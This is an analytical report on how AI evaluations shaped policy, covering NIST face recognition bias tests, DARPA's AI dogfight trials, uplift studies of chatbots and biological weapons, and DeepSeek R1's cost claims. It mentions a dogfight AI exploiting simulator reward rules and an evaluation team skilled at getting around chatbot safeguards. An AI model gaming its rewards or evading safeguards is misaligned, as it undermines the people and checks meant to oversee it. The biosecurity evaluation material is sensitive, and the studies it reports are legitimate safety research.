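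Critics overstated the evaluation's findings in the same direction. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website, wrote that NIST had found algorithms "across the board" unready, although the report identified some with no detectable racial difference in false positives. EPIC's *NIST Study Finds Extensive Bias in Face Surveillance Technology* (2019) cited the figure "up to 100 times" next to a call for a worldwide moratorium, without mentioning those algorithms. Wolfe and Dastin (2019), in *U.S. government study finds racial bias in facial recognition tools*, were more careful and specified that the range of 10 to 100 times applied to "many" algorithms in one-to-one matching.

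Even NIST's own witness misstated one of the report's findings. When Maloney asked Charles Romine, who ran the laboratory responsible for the report, how much higher the rate was for women, he agreed to "ten to 100," though the report gives a factor of two to five. He promised to check the exact number.

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, by contrast, argued that "undetectable" differences in the best systems cast doubt on claims that the technology is inherently biased. That is a fair response to anyone who thinks bias is unavoidable, but it doesn't reassure people whose local police bought one of the other systems.

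The association's lobbyist, Jake Parker, also told Congress that only four of 116 verification algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group in the arrest photographs. This is compatible with the critics' figure, because a rate of 0.3% for one group is 100 times higher than a rate of 0.003% for another, but still well below 1%. At a passport gate, a rate of 0.3% would let through three of every thousand impostors. But if a police search made errors at the same rate per comparison, searching the ACLU's 25,000 photographs for one innocent person would give about 75 false matches. Parker's figure is therefore of little use for judging police searches, where false matches can lead to false accusations.

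Before NIST reported, some critics had also confused face recognition, which compares two photographs, with programs that guess a person's gender from one. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found error rates above 30% for darker-skinned women in the gender programs. Grother and colleagues complained that people widely cited such studies against face recognition, as Amazon had before them. But NIST then found large racial differences in most face recognition algorithms too, as Buolamwini had suspected.

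Some legislators thought the use of facial recognition mattered more than its accuracy. Mark Meadows, a Republican, knew that the ACLU had used a threshold of 80%, and expected false positives to disappear "within months". He was more worried that the government would identify Gomez correctly and misuse the result. Stephen Lynch, a Democrat, made a similar argument. The ACLU insisted that a higher threshold would not remove the danger of surveillance, but its demonstration was about errors, which a company can address with a better algorithm.

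### The results since

NIST now calls its programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). *FRTE Demographics* lists a follow-up report from July 2022 and a table, last updated in March 2025, that summarises how both kinds of error vary by age, sex and race in one-to-one algorithms. The table is more useful to a buyer than the widely quoted range of 10 to 100.

The leading algorithms have become hard to tell apart on the older tests. In August, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* that developers were now competing on demographic differences, difficult photographs and performance in real use. In October, NIST began requiring newcomers to its one-to-many test to first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). Any later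 claim about "most algorithms" in the one-to-many test will therefore describe a more accurate group than the one NIST examined in 2019.

Meadows's forecast has not come true. More than six years after the forecast, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) found that the ranking of the best algorithms kept changing while the differences between demographic groups remained.

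## Simulated dogfights and the US Air Force's autonomous aircraft

NIST published its findings on 189 face recognition algorithms, but the US military was less consistent about publishing results for AI that flies fighter jets. It streamed a simulated dogfight to the public in August 2020, then tested AI in a real aircraft and did not say who won. By 2026 the Air Force was buying uncrewed combat aircraft, although the demonstrations were probably not the main reason.

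### Five fights in a simulator

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, wanted AI to handle close combat so that a pilot could command several aircraft at once. Its Air Combat Evolution programme would test AI in simulation, then on small drones and finally on full-size jets. A preliminary contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, was meant to test whether AI could learn to dogfight at all. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the event. Eight teams took part, including the large defence contractor Lockheed Martin and, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), a four-person firm.

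APL staged the contest like a video-game tournament, with a logo, a promotional film and studio commentators. The final was planned as a closed event in April 2020 with many VIPs, as Brett Darcey of the winning company, Heron Systems, recalled in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020). Because of the pandemic, the organisers moved it online and opened it to everyone. About 10,000 people from 93 countries had registered before the organisers closed the list, according to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020), and the video later drew more than 440,000 views.

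Heron, which had about 30 employees, won the tournament on 20 August. Its program shot down other programs 213 times and lost 16 times, by the Center for Public Integrity's count. It then won all five fights against a pilot with the call sign Banger, who never fired a shot. Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

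If Heron's program and the pilot had been equally good, the program would have won all five fights only about 3% of the time. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed Martin's program, which lost to Heron's in the final, also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0. Together these results are good evidence that the best programs could beat skilled pilots under the contest's rules, but those rules greatly favored the programs.

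### Why the program attacked head-on

Heron trained its program by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The reward depended mainly on how directly the aircraft pointed at its opponent and how close the two were. Many versions of the program fought each other in a league, and Heron kept the winners. The version Heron entered had trained on 31 years of simulated flying.

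Nobody programmed the tactic the AI used most, which was to fly straight at the opponent and fire. Darcey thought it emerged because versions of the AI became so good at conventional manoeuvres that their fights kept ending in draws. Those that also learned to shoot head-on won more often.

The simulator made this tactic unusually effective. It did not model bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide extending from its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

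(3,000 − d) / 2,500,

so an aircraft did twice as much damage at 1,000 feet as at 2,000. Two jets flying at each other at 500 miles per hour close the distance by about 1,470 feet every second, which means they cross the whole damage zone in about 1.7 seconds. The simulator accepted new commands 50 times a second, and a program can use such a short moment much better than a person can.

A fight ended when an aircraft ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet, or after five minutes. The rules Pope and colleagues list include no penalty for near-collisions. Under Air Force training rules, pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart, a distance two jets closing at about 1,500 feet per second cover in a third of a second. Banger began the match by following the rules he had trained under. The program had no such rules, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the program exploited his habits.

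### Perfect information

The simulator also gave each program its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health. A real aircraft has to estimate most of this from imperfect sensors and can't measure its opponent's health at all. Banger's virtual reality headset displayed information intended to match what the program received, but he still had to read it and react. GTRI, the research institute behind one of the losing teams, pointed out that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality.

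Lockheed Martin's team discovered by accident that its program was sensitive to tiny errors. When the team ran the program on a different type of graphics chip, identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about a millionth, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. The differences built up over a fight and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places during training. Errors from a real radar would be far larger, and the program had never had to handle them.

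A human could beat Heron's program given time to adapt. In early 2021 it fought Sungho, a video-game player who had won an online dogfighting tournament. He lost the first several fights but shot it down in one of the five, according to Overt Defense's *Gamer Pilot Scores Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco* (2021). Heron said Sungho had shown an ability to learn during a match that AI did not yet have. Banger had also survived longer with each fight, but like Lee Sedol against AlphaGo, he had only five rounds to find a weakness.

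### What DARPA and the Pentagon made of it

DARPA was open about most of these limits. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, said the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone (Pressman, *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*, 2020). He also said that even a perfect system would need about ten years to reach a combat jet such as the F-16. Justin Mock, a DARPA commentator, called the result "a giant leap" but said it showed AI working only "in this limited area" (Breaking Defense, *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*, 2020). Aviation Today (2020) noted that perfect information is never available in a real theatre of war.

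Darcey readily agreed that his program had a great advantage over the pilot, but said the point was to show that people should take the technology seriously. The match supports that modest claim. Javorsek had a similar aim and said he would consider the event a success if it convinced just a couple of pilots. The trials had fixed rules and counted losses, as an evaluation does, but DARPA openly intended them to persuade.

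On 9 September, Defense Secretary Mark Esper told a Pentagon AI conference that the "resounding victory" had shown algorithms outperforming humans "in virtual dogfights". *AI To Fly In Dogfight Tests By 2024*, in Breaking Defense, also quotes him promising "a real-world competition" between full-size aircraft in 2024. Although Esper specified that the match was virtual, *A Fighter Pilot Will Dogfight an AI-Controlled Jet in 2024, Esper Says* (2020) reports that he also spoke of the "tectonic impact of machine learning on the future of warfighting". Five simulated gunfights are very little evidence for such an impact. Chinese military writers had similarly drawn conclusions about war from the game of Go.

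Esper probably used the dogfight as an illustration rather than as the basis of his argument. The military's own report of the speech, *Esper Says Artificial Intelligence Will Change the Battlefield* (Garamone, 2020), does not mention the dogfight. According to the report, he argued mostly from Russian and Chinese weapons and from American experience in the 1991 Gulf War.

The contest Esper announced as a sequel to the match was also part of an existing test plan. DARPA had designed its programme to end with full-size aircraft and had scheduled the first one-against-one dogfights in the air for early 2023. A spokesperson declined to call these a competition between humans and AI and emphasised teamwork instead.

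### From the simulator to a real F-16

In 2021 DARPA made the simulated fights more realistic by adding a missile and having two AI-controlled aircraft face one opponent, TWZ reported. The Air Force Test Pilot School in California then installed AI programs in the X-62A, an F-16 modified for experiments. Between 1 and 16 December 2022 these programs flew it in 12 tests, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Some practised dogfighting and others longer-range combat, all against simulated opponents.

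In September 2023, at least five months later than DARPA had planned, the X-62A flew against a real, piloted F-16. The testers moved from defensive manoeuvres to attacks and then to nose-to-nose passes. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. That distance was a sensible safety margin, but it meant the flights did not repeat the very close attacks that the simulator had rewarded most. The X-62A always carried safety pilots, as The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) reported, and they could take control if necessary.

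DARPA (2024) announced the flights the following April as the first of their kind. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* added that the team had made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, in less than a year. This is impressive evidence that engineers could keep altering an AI pilot and still fly it. It doesn't show how well the AI fought, and GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* noted that the military did not specify the outcome.

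| Test | Opponent | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, August 2020 | Other programs, then a pilot | The scores, with video of the final day |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | The number of flights and types of combat |
| X-62A, September 2023 | A crewed F-16 | The manoeuvres, speed and closest distance, but not who won |

The military has an obvious reason for secrecy, since a rival would like to know how good its AI is and what defeats it. But without the missing result, the public knows the most about the least realistic test and cannot tell whether the program kept its advantage when it moved from perfect information to real flight.

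In the Air Force's version of the announcement, Kohler (2024) quotes the school's chief test pilot as saying that its lessons applied to every task an autonomous system might perform. This is plausible for lessons about testing, such as how to change software quickly without endangering the crew. It would be wrong about fighting skill, because outmanoeuvring one F-16 does not show that a program can find a hidden target or work with a human wingman. Darcey had said in 2020 that Heron's program could not accept any human input and would respond badly if a wingman did something unexpected.

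The programme also tried to measure pilots' trust in the AI. Test pilots flew in L-29 training jets at the University of Iowa, managing a wider battle while AI did the dogfighting. Sensors in the cockpit recorded their physical reactions, which DARPA (2023) described as clues to whether a pilot trusted the AI. These readings are useful for designing a cockpit, but a pilot can be calm about an unreliable system or nervous about a reliable one. To find out whether the trust is justified, testers have to compare it with how often the system fails.

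### The secretary's flight

On 2 May 2024 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the front cockpit of the X-62A while AI controlled it. The Air Force had announced in April that he would soon do so, and the team had been running tests since that month to prepare, according to Johns Hopkins APL. The Associated Press and NBC could watch if they agreed to publish nothing until the flight was over. The Associated Press report, as carried by VOA, described the flight's purpose as a "public statement of confidence" in AI's future role in air combat.

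After landing, Kendall said, "It's a security risk not to have it." He also said he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons (Copp, 2024, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*). His point about security is about rival countries and doesn't depend on how the flight went. His trust in the AI does depend on the flight, and one flight cannot justify that trust.

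Kendall's willingness to fly in the aircraft is good evidence that the Air Force believed it was safe. But a system that went badly wrong on one flight in 100 would still complete a single flight safely 99% of the time, and 21 flights in a row about 81% of the time. Deciding to fire also requires abilities that a mock dogfight barely tests, such as telling an enemy from an airliner or a friendly aircraft. Anyone who infers those abilities from good flying is confusing performance with competence, in Brooks's terms.

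Kendall was better placed than most spectators to judge the flight, though. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* that he described himself as an aerospace engineer at heart and attended briefings at the Test Pilot School that morning. As secretary, he could also see results that the public could not. His confidence may have rested on much better evidence than the flight, but reporters had only the flight to show their readers.

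### Did the demonstrations move money?

The military was already planning a fleet of 1,000 uncrewed aircraft when Kendall flew, according to the Associated Press caption in Newsday, so the flight can't have prompted the plan, though it may have helped him defend it. The 2020 match could have had more influence because it came earlier, but the Air Force was already developing uncrewed aircraft then. Its Skyborg project was working on autonomous drones cheap enough to risk losing in combat, and Heron had already held a small subcontract on it, Janes reported four days after the match.

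Contracts and fleet targets show how much the Air Force has committed, but not why. The dates fit the theory that the Air Force wanted these aircraft anyway and that the demonstrations made it easier to persuade Congress and its own pilots to accept them.

The Air Force has now made a large commitment to autonomous aircraft. In June 2026 it awarded General Atomics and Anduril its first production contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). Anduril's Ohio factory finished its first aircraft on 27 July, according to Stassis (2026, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*), who calls it semi-autonomous. Up to six designs could go forward in the programme's second round, and the concept stage could end by May 2027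 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*). In September the Air Force was planning at least 500 of the aircraft by 2032, more than it had recently said, as well as 500 new drones to succeed its MQ-9s (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

Javorsek predicted in 2020 that AI of this kind would probably reach uncrewed aircraft before crewed ones. But the Air Force is choosing the software separately from the aircraft. Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, reports that it selected six companies for mission autonomy software in June. Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* describes a continuing competition that includes three firms other than the two aircraft makers. Choosing the software separately lets the Air Force replace it as AI improves, so the choice doesn't necessarily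 reflect doubt about AI. Still, the Air Force began buying the aircraft before it had finished choosing the AI to fly them, which would be strange if AI's skill in dogfights had been the main reason to buy.

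## Biological weapons: private briefings, a box of test tubes and controlled studies

Much of the evidence on chatbots and biological weapons reached American officials in private, unlike the simulated dogfights, which thousands of people watched. In October 2023, after months of briefings, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that singled out biological weapons. The first controlled studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack came out three months later and found no statistically significant effect.

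### A black box at the White House

In spring 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a small black box into a meeting with White House officials. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that, if assembled correctly, would make a pathogen that could start a pandemic, and that a chatbot had provided the recipe.

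*Biological weapons from AI?* (2024), a blog post by the chemist Chemjobber, quotes more of the story. Casagrande's findings concerned the chatbot Claude, and Anthropic, the AI company that makes it, left him free to share them with the government. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, bought the synthetic DNA for one of the pathogens Claude had suggested. The contents of the test tubes could not infect anyone without skilled laboratory work. Casagrande also warned the officials that AI might soon help design pathogens worse than existing ones.

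Even basic facts about this closed-door demonstration are in dispute. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that Esvelt asked ChatGPT, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, and packed the box himself. Both chatbots may have played a part. In an evaluation, the testers would have recorded the model, its version and the questions.

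The box was a prop showing that a chatbot could name ingredients and that an MIT professor could buy them. A DNA supplier has good reason to trust an MIT professor, so his purchase reveals little about what a stranger could get. The officials also couldn't tell how much of the recipe a search engine would have supplied. Chemjobber wrote "God it's easy to fool non-scientists" and suggested that a raw steak would have proved as much. That criticism is too harsh, because DNA for a particular pathogen is much closer to a weapon than a steak is. But the tubes gave no evidence about whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

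Some writers drew that conclusion anyway. *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon* (Hiebert, 2025) says the "stunt confirmed" that anyone with an internet connection could conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction. But two trained scientists had prepared the box, so it did not show what people without training could do.

### Anthropic's tests and an MIT class

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that the company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. He wrote in his testimony that the models of the time could supply some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably" (Amodei, 2023). Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing steps within two to three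 years unless developers added safeguards.

This was the nearest thing to an evaluation that officials heard about in 2023, but the testimony included no scores, no number of testers and no comparison with people who had only a search engine. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, since they could help an attacker. Amodei offered any senator a fuller private briefing. He also said that all the officials and outside researchers Anthropic had briefed found the results "disquieting", though this is the company's own account of their reaction. The forecast had the largest implications of anything in the testimony, but it was not a measurement.

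It affected the senators who were present. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported that senators of both parties were particularly worried about a biological attack.

The third piece of evidence was an exercise in an MIT class. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots, which run on large language models, for help in causing a pandemic. The chatbots suggested possible pathogens and pointed to published methods and commercial suppliers. The students did no laboratory work, and no group worked without chatbots for comparison. The paper calls this "a qualitative classroom exercise" and concedes that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole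 process. Its abstract is much bolder, predicting that chatbots will make pandemic agents "widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identify them. The Decoder covered the exercise under the headline *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*, although the students had created only a list of things to look up.

These warnings were also less independent than they looked. An official who counted a briefing, a paper and a testimony as three separate warnings would have counted some of the same people twice. Esvelt both bought the DNA and was a senior author of the classroom paper. Anthropic gave the Senate testimony, and according to Bloomberg Law, the box came out of work on the company's chatbot.

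### From briefing to executive order

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. It created a category, the dual-use foundation model, for large, broadly trained models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. The definition's first example is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers of such models had to tell the government what their own tests showed about biological weapons.

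Until officials worked out better criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order commissioned two studies of the risk, one from the Department of Homeland Security and one from the National Academies. It also called for a framework for screening synthetic DNA, in which suppliers check both the sequence and the customer before shipping the DNA. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* points out that the screening rule applied to federally funded research.

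The order does not mention the briefings, so the case that they shaped it depends mainly on timing and on how well its provisions fit what officials had seen.

| Provision | What officials had seen or heard | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report their tests on biological weapons | Amodei's call for compulsory testing, with national security risks first | Testing promises that seven companies had made through the White House four days before he testified |
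| Federally funded researchers buy DNA from suppliers that screen | The DNA in Casagrande's box | Calls for universal screening, which date from 2006 |
| A lower threshold for models trained on biological data | Casagrande's warning about new pathogens, but no demonstration of one | Researchers' separate concern about specialised design software |

DNA screening seems the closest match to what the officials had just seen, a box of DNA that someone had bought, but it is also the provision with the strongest rival explanation. Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* (2023) reported the day after the signing that scientists had long complained of loopholes, and that the government described the risks as "potentially made worse by AI". The order directed officials to build on existing government guidance. AI probably gave people who already wanted stricter screening a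 chance to get it.

The briefings more likely influenced the reporting duty, which focuses on non-experts and non-state actors, as Casagrande and Amodei did. But others were making the argument too. Amodei noted in his testimony that Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, had raised similar concerns in the Senate in March. Drafts of the order from before and after Casagrande's visit would be much better evidence than this resemblance.

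It is even harder to tell what the intelligence agencies believed. They sponsored *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (LaLonde, Tobias and Tsang, 2024), but the report carries a notice that its findings are not an official position.

### Two studies with no clear effect

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI system and without it. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, ran one for RAND using models from summer 2023. Twelve teams of three played attackers, and each wrote a plan for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours.

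Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, separately for biology and for operations. The researchers combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, so that a plan that failed on one side could not make up for it on the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave

√(4.50 × 1.25) ≈ 2.37.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

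Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models' abilities as assistants. Twelve teams are too few to support such a firm conclusion. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better, and a gain of 0.8 would have been a sizeable improvement on 3.52. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the results for the teams that used it reflect its safeguards as much as its knowledge.

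The people in a team seem to have mattered more than the chatbot. An extra team, skilled at getting around safeguards, received the highest score, 5.24, though it skipped the group review that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Its chat logs showed that it got its biology mostly from reading scientific papers. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or AI came last and third from last, although both had a chatbot.

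On 31 January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a larger but much shorter study. Its 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Each had up to five hours for five written research tasks. A random half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and graders did not know who had used it. On a 10-point accuracy scale, the experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the difference in the other group was 0.25 points, but neither difference was statistically significant.

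OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 people it could detect only very large effects. It had also given the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, which the students did not get. The experts' larger gain may have come from the missing safeguards rather than their expertise. If so, a study of the public version would have underestimated what someone who stole or modified the model could do with it.

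Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned policymakers not to treat either study as conclusive. A difference that isn't statistically significant can't be distinguished from chance, but it may still be real, and the averages in OpenAI's study suggested that AI helped somewhat. Both studies are still evidence against the strong claim that the chatbots of 2023 had already made it easy to plan an attack.

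### Stronger models and harder questions

Opinion then shifted quickly. In December 2024 researchers from Stanford, MIT and elsewhere reviewed the literature and found no immediate risk from current models. Four months later, *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts, OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the level it calls "high risk". War on the Rocks (2026) reports that o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It also reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4 could significantly help novices plan how to produce a weapon, and that the company applied its strictest safeguards for the first time.

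These were developers' judgements about their own products, and they concerned planning. They still deserve weight, because stricter safeguards cost a company money and annoy legitimate customers. But a developer can sensibly tighten safeguards on a reasonable suspicion, so doing so is weaker evidence of danger than it may appear.

RAND also published a paper with nearly the opposite message to its 2024 report. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued from examples that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. The two papers don't flatly contradict each other, because models had improved in between and the papers used different kinds of evidence. Brent and McKelvey's examples were meant to show that a model can give good guidance, whereas Mouton and colleagues had asked whether guidance made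 people's plans better on average.

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments. Experts answered only 21.1% of its text-only questions correctly, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how one recent model was tested on it. Leading models now outperform experts on several tests of this kind. The report notes that text-only results don't represent the whole test, in which 172 of 279 questions need images.

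### 153 novices in a laboratory

Testing whether such knowledge helps a beginner do the work requires a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. Earlier public studies of hands-on work, including one by Anthropic, were short or had at most ten participants.

From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and restricted the other 76 to the ordinary internet. Participants received no instructions for the tasks, so they had to find out how to do them and pick the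 right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. A very large effect is therefore unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but the effect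 could still be large enough to concern a security agency.

### Why the tests disagree

A model can beat virologists on a question test and still add little in the laboratory, partly because the two kinds of study make different comparisons. The question test compares a model with an expert, while the trial compared beginners who had a model and the internet with beginners who had only the internet. People can already learn a lot from the internet alone, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

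The virologist who wrote a test question has also already noticed the problem and chosen the relevant facts. A beginner looking at a failed experiment may not know which detail matters, and so may never ask the model the question it could answer. Reading a correct description of a delicate technique also doesn't give someone the manual skill to perform it.

Small errors also add up over a long procedure. If advice is right 90% of the time at each of 22 steps, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the attempt, the chance of success is 0.9²², or about 10%. This exaggerates the participants' difficulty, because they could try again as often as time allowed, but it shows how most users of a model with an excellent score could still fail to finish. In one task the models did often give wrong answers. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to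 ask for the correct ones.

Access to a model also changed what people thought of it. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped, while those who had it became less convinced that it was helping. An official who has watched a demonstration but never tried to do the work with a chatbot is in much the same position as the participants without AI.

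The trial could understate or overstate what a real attacker could do. An attacker might take longer than eight weeks, recruit a trained biologist or use a newer model than those in the trial, which are now more than a year old. But an attacker would also have to obtain a fully equipped laboratory and unfiltered models, which the participants already had.

### Too early, or early enough?

CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, describes two camps in a debate about the risk of biological attacks that long predates chatbots. Sceptics point to the many ways such an attack can fail and to the lack of major attacks despite decades of warnings. Mouton and colleagues looked up roughly 210,000 terrorist attacks from the past fifty years and found that 36 involved a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero among those 36. Pessimists reply that experiments have shown how easily scientists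 can now construct powerful viruses, and that the necessary knowledge is becoming easier to get.

The sceptics are right about the evidence of 2023. The box of test tubes and most of the classroom exercise would have looked the same if the chatbot had added nothing to a web search. Amodei's tests could in principle have been much better evidence, but few people outside the briefings could judge them.

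His forecast, which covered July 2025 to July 2026, has come partly true. By the start of that period, his own company and OpenAI were treating the danger as serious enough for new safeguards. But he had predicted that AI might fill in all the missing pieces, and in the summer of 2025 about 95% of novices with the best models still failed to complete the core tasks. In January 2026 he called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about", The Star reports.

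On balance, the officials acted reasonably, even though they didn't yet have good evidence. The order didn't ban any model. It asked for reports, studies and DNA screening, all of which the government could drop easily if the danger turned out to be small. Waiting for proof would have taken more than two years, until the novice trial, and by then developers had improved on the models it tested. A box of test tubes and an unpublished study would have been a very poor basis for forbidding companies to release chatbots.

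### What survived the order

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the requirement that developers report their tests on biological weapons. The policy on DNA screening lasted longer. Biden's science office had issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) the previous April, and in May 2025 Trump directed the same office to update it through Executive Order 14292, on biological research. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that this order renewed the link between screening and federal research money. Trump's AI Action Plan then called for the government to enforce the rule instead of accepting institutions' word that they comply.

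This pattern fits the earlier evidence about causes. The provision that biosecurity experts had wanted since 2006 survived a change of president, while the provision most closely tied to the warnings of 2023 disappeared. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, places the 2025 order in a long bipartisan tradition.

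A government can keep a biosecurity rule and still lose the staff who carry it out. Staff cuts early in Trump's second term left the White House short of biosecurity expertise, and by August 2026 it was trying to rebuild its defences as fears about AI grew, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). That June, the newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026) reported a new executive order on AI and open letters pressing for DNA screening. Harvard's Belfer Center still describes the safeguards on leading models as mostly voluntary, and notes that screening does not bind the whole private market. Conditions on research grants reach universities, but not an attacker working without a grant.

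## DeepSeek, leaderboards and official tests of Chinese models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 on 20 January 2025. It published benchmark scores, offered R1 in a free app and posted the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that others could run it on their own computers. Anyone could therefore try R1, whereas the officials who saw Casagrande's test tubes in 2023 could not check what the chatbot had contributed. American politicians reacted to R1 within days, but the US government's first published evaluation of it came eight months after the release.

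### A free app and a $5.6 million figure

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek's paper compared it with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. R1 scored 79.8% to o1's 79.2% on a set of American competition maths problems, and 71.5% to o1's 75.7% on a selection of GPQA's science questions. DeepSeek chose and ran the tests itself, but outsiders with enough computing power could repeat them, unlike the demonstrations in a launch video.

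The number that caused most surprise came from an earlier paper. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model from which it later built R1, had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

DeepSeek stated that this figure covered only V3's official training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, the price of buying the chips and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. The figure is useful for comparing training runs, but many commentators compared it with American companies' whole budgets for data centres, which made DeepSeek look hundreds or thousands of times more efficient.

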